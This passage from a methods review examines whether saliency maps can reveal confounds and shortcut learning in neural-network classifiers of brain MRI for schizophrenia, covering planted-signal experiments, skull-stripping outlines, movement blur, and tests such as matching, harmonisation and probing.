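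Patients with the same diagnosis also differ in ways that affect classification. Di Camillo and colleagues found that classifiers did better in samples with more severe hallucinations and delusions. Researchers who compute maps only for correctly classified patients, as Jelitzki and colleagues did, may therefore produce maps mostly of people with severe symptoms.

Hahn and colleagues looked for subtypes using a different model, which measures how well each person's pattern of grey matter matches the normal distribution of various brain chemicals. They found two subtypes, one involving mainly structures deep in the brain and the other spread across the cortex and deeper structures. Clustering software can divide almost any group of people, so the subtypes need replication, but they show why an average map could mislead.

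A network might rely on region A in half the patients and on region B in the rest. If the saliency values for A and B are (10, 0) in the first group and (0, 10) in the second, the average is (5, 5), which matches no patient's map. The average map's centre of mass lies halfway between A and B, perhaps in a region that the network ignores in every patient. Researchers can check for this by reporting the average map together with the share of individual maps that highlight each region.

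The patterns a network detects may not be specific to schizophrenia either. When Hahn and colleagues applied their grey matter model to people with depression and bipolar disorder, it distinguished them from controls with balanced accuracies of 61%. Shared biology could explain this, and so could shared medication or habits.

### Planting a confound and looking for it

Munroe and colleagues say that one benefit of interpretable methods is catching networks that reach the right decision for the wrong reason. Researchers can test whether saliency maps catch such networks by planting a confound in the training images.

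*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The network had to estimate bone maturity from the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the images of children before puberty, so that the network could recognise this group from the tag alone. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

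They then checked that the network used the tag by adding it to images the network had placed in other categories. They counted the network as dependent on the tag only if more than 85% of these images switched to "pre-puberty". In the normal networks they trained for comparison, no planted signal caused a switch more than 10% of the time.

The table gives the SSIM between the maps of tagged images and an ideal map that marks only the tag. A perfect match would score 1.

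| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, but they also marked it when the network didn't. With the dog photographs, the difference was small, and the plain gradient marked the tag more when the network didn't use it. A bright tag in one of these maps therefore doesn't show that the network depended on the tag.

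A researcher who doesn't suspect a tag might look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps of such images and found similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods on hand X-rays, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps from guided backpropagation differed less, with a similarity of 0.75. But a difference alone wouldn't show that a network had learned a shortcut, because networks trained from different random seeds can also produce different maps.

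Blur was harder to find than tags or stripes. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This result is the most relevant to head movement, although the planted blur affected only the background.

The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. For a network that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 when participants were told about possible planted signals.

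### Evidence that maps can find shortcuts

By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation. Experiments that plant a signal in the training data can compare networks trained with and without it. Schizophrenia researchers can't make this comparison because they have no network that they know to be free of confounds.

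*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with outlines of the objects in each picture and summarises the results over many images. In tests on photographs, the summaries revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, including some that barely affected accuracy. Summaries can show rare patterns that someone looking at individual maps would miss. But the method only works for shortcuts that match an outlined part of the picture, such as a logo or a patch of snow.

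The best-known success of saliency maps now looks less certain. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that LRP had revealed a network was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings and found that the maps highlighted watermarks even for networks whose training images had none.

For the networks that learned to rely on the watermark, its absence was as strong evidence for a cat as its presence was for a dog. Maps of what these networks had learned should therefore have marked the watermark's position in both cases, but the maps gave that position extra importance only when the watermark was present.

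### Confounds without a location

Many confounds in brain scans affect the whole image, unlike a tag, which has a position that a map can mark. Suppose one scanner makes every voxel slightly brighter, and a network identifies that scanner by averaging all 262,144 voxels. The gradient is then 1/262,144 at every voxel, so the map is faithful but shows the reader no pattern. If the network instead averaged the 100 voxels of a tag, the gradient at each would be 1/100, more than 2,600 times as large.

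Blur from movement produces a more misleading map. A network can measure sharpness only at edges, so a faithful map would mark the borders of the ventricles and the folds of the cortex. A network detecting enlarged ventricles or a thinner cortex would use the same places, so the map would seem to show anatomical differences even if the network was measuring movement.

### Skull removal and the edge of the brain

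Preparing the scans can also introduce cues. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They made eight versions of each scan, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or in pure black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. They trained the same kind of 3D network on each version up to 30 times, and kept each person's scans within a single data split.

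| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale | 71% | 82% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 63% | 78% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 73% | 80% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78% | 82% |

The low threshold turns nearly all brain tissue white, so once the skull is removed, the image shows little except the brain's outline. A network trained on these silhouettes was right 78% of the time, only 4 percentage points below one trained on the full images. With the skull left in, accuracy at the same threshold was 63%. Most of that 15-point difference must come from the outline that the skull-removal software drew.

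Tinauer and colleagues' description of this as a shortcut is only partly convincing, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its outline contains real information about the illness. At the higher thresholds, the images also show the ventricles and the hippocampus, and with the high threshold the network reached 78% even with the skull in place. However, the researchers had already warped every brain to fit the same template, so the remaining differences in outline may partly reflect imperfect warping or mistakes by the software, both of which could be more common in shrunken brains. Comparing the automatic outlines with hand-drawn ones would help separate these causes from the shrinkage itself.

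The accuracy figures are better evidence than the saliency maps in the same study. Those maps also concentrated at the edge of the brain, but Tinauer and colleagues made them with an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions, and Siegel and colleagues suspected that such rules are biased towards sharp boundaries. Without the black-and-white images, nobody could have told whether the emphasis on the edge came from the network or the attribution method. Even with them, the evidence is indirect, because a network trained on full scans may not use the outline even though it could. The full-scan network's maps had an average correlation of 0.58 with the silhouette network's maps.

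This result makes it harder to interpret the four schizophrenia networks that Jelitzki and colleagues rejected because their maps lay mostly outside the brain. After the skull is removed, the background has the same value in everyone, but its border varies, so a voxel just outside one person's brain can be inside another's. Map intensity near the edge might therefore correctly show that a network uses the brain's outline, whether that outline reflects the illness or the software. Intensity far from the brain would be harder to explain this way.

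Researchers could test whether the brain's outline is enough to classify the scans by training the seven networks on silhouettes of the 192 brains. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the outline helps little and that Grad-CAM misplaced the intensity. If the AUC were near 0.8, the networks could have classified the scans without any information from inside the brain.

### What matching and harmonisation can do

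Matching removes a confound before training. *Towards collaborative data science in mental health research* describes a three-site study in which researchers paired 498 patients with 498 healthy people of the same age and sex, and set aside another 567 healthy people to check how often the classifier wrongly labelled someone a patient. Close matching prevents a network from gaining accuracy by recognising age or sex alone, a possibility that a saliency map can't rule out. The network may still use age-related features as suppressor variables, and matching for antipsychotic use is hardly possible because healthy people don't take these drugs.

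Harmonisation adjusts the measurements so that different scanners give comparable values. The simplest version subtracts each site's average. This can remove part of the illness's effect if sites have different shares of patients. Suppose two equally large sites have identical scanners, the illness lowers some measure from 0 to −1, and patients make up 80% of participants at one site and 20% at the other. The site averages are −0.8 and −0.2. Subtracting them shrinks the difference between all patients and all controls from 1 to 0.64. The three-site study avoided this by calculating the averages from healthy people only. In the example, both of those averages are 0, so the difference remains 1.

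Subtracting averages won't remove a scanner's effect on contrast or sharpness. Linear regression can also leave effects behind, because it subtracts only a straight-line effect of age or another variable. If a measure has the values 1, 0 and 1 at ages 20, 35 and 50, the best straight line through them is flat, so the correction removes none of the age effect.

Zhang and colleagues found that linear correction for confounds made little or no difference to accuracy. Their own network, which separates features related to disease from those related to age, sex and site, was more accurate on all seven of their datasets. But higher accuracy is weak evidence that a confound has been removed. If a confound helps a network on data like its training data, removing it should lower accuracy on that data. They also checked that each set of features correlated with the intended variable, which is more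 relevant.

### Testing for the confound directly

Testing on an unseen site reveals shortcuts specific to one scanner or hospital, because they stop working elsewhere. But a network that detected only the effects of antipsychotics could still pass this test at every site, because patients there take these drugs too.

Researchers can also freeze the trained network and train a simple classifier to predict a confound, such as the scanner, a movement rating or a drug dose, from the values in the network's last layer. If no classifier can do this, the network's score can't depend on the confound, because the score is computed from those same values. One simple classifier's failure is weaker evidence, since it may have missed a complicated relationship. If the classifier succeeds, the values contain information about the confound, but the network may not use it to compute the score.

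A more direct way to test whether a classifier uses a feature is to edit that feature in the scan. *RoentMod* (2025) does this for chest X-rays, using an image generator to change chosen features and see how a diagnostic network responds. A similar test for schizophrenia could add realistic movement blur to a sharp scan and record the change in the classifier's score. This requires some care, because the editing tool might leave artefacts of its own.

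| Confound | Does matching on age and sex remove it? | Can it still help at a new hospital? | A direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | no | rarely | scan the same people on both scanners |
| Head movement | no | yes | scan the same people lying still and moving slightly |
| Antipsychotics | no | yes | scan patients before and after randomly assigned changes in treatment |
| Age and sex | yes, if the match is close | yes, if the new groups differ in the same way | compare the scores of healthy people of different ages |

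Researchers can do an easier check with existing data by comparing scores within one group. Healthy controls do not have schizophrenia, so if those who moved more in the scanner consistently get higher scores, movement or something that accompanies it is raising them. Among patients, researchers can test whether scores rise with the total amount of antipsychotics a person has taken, after adjusting for how long and how severely they have been ill.
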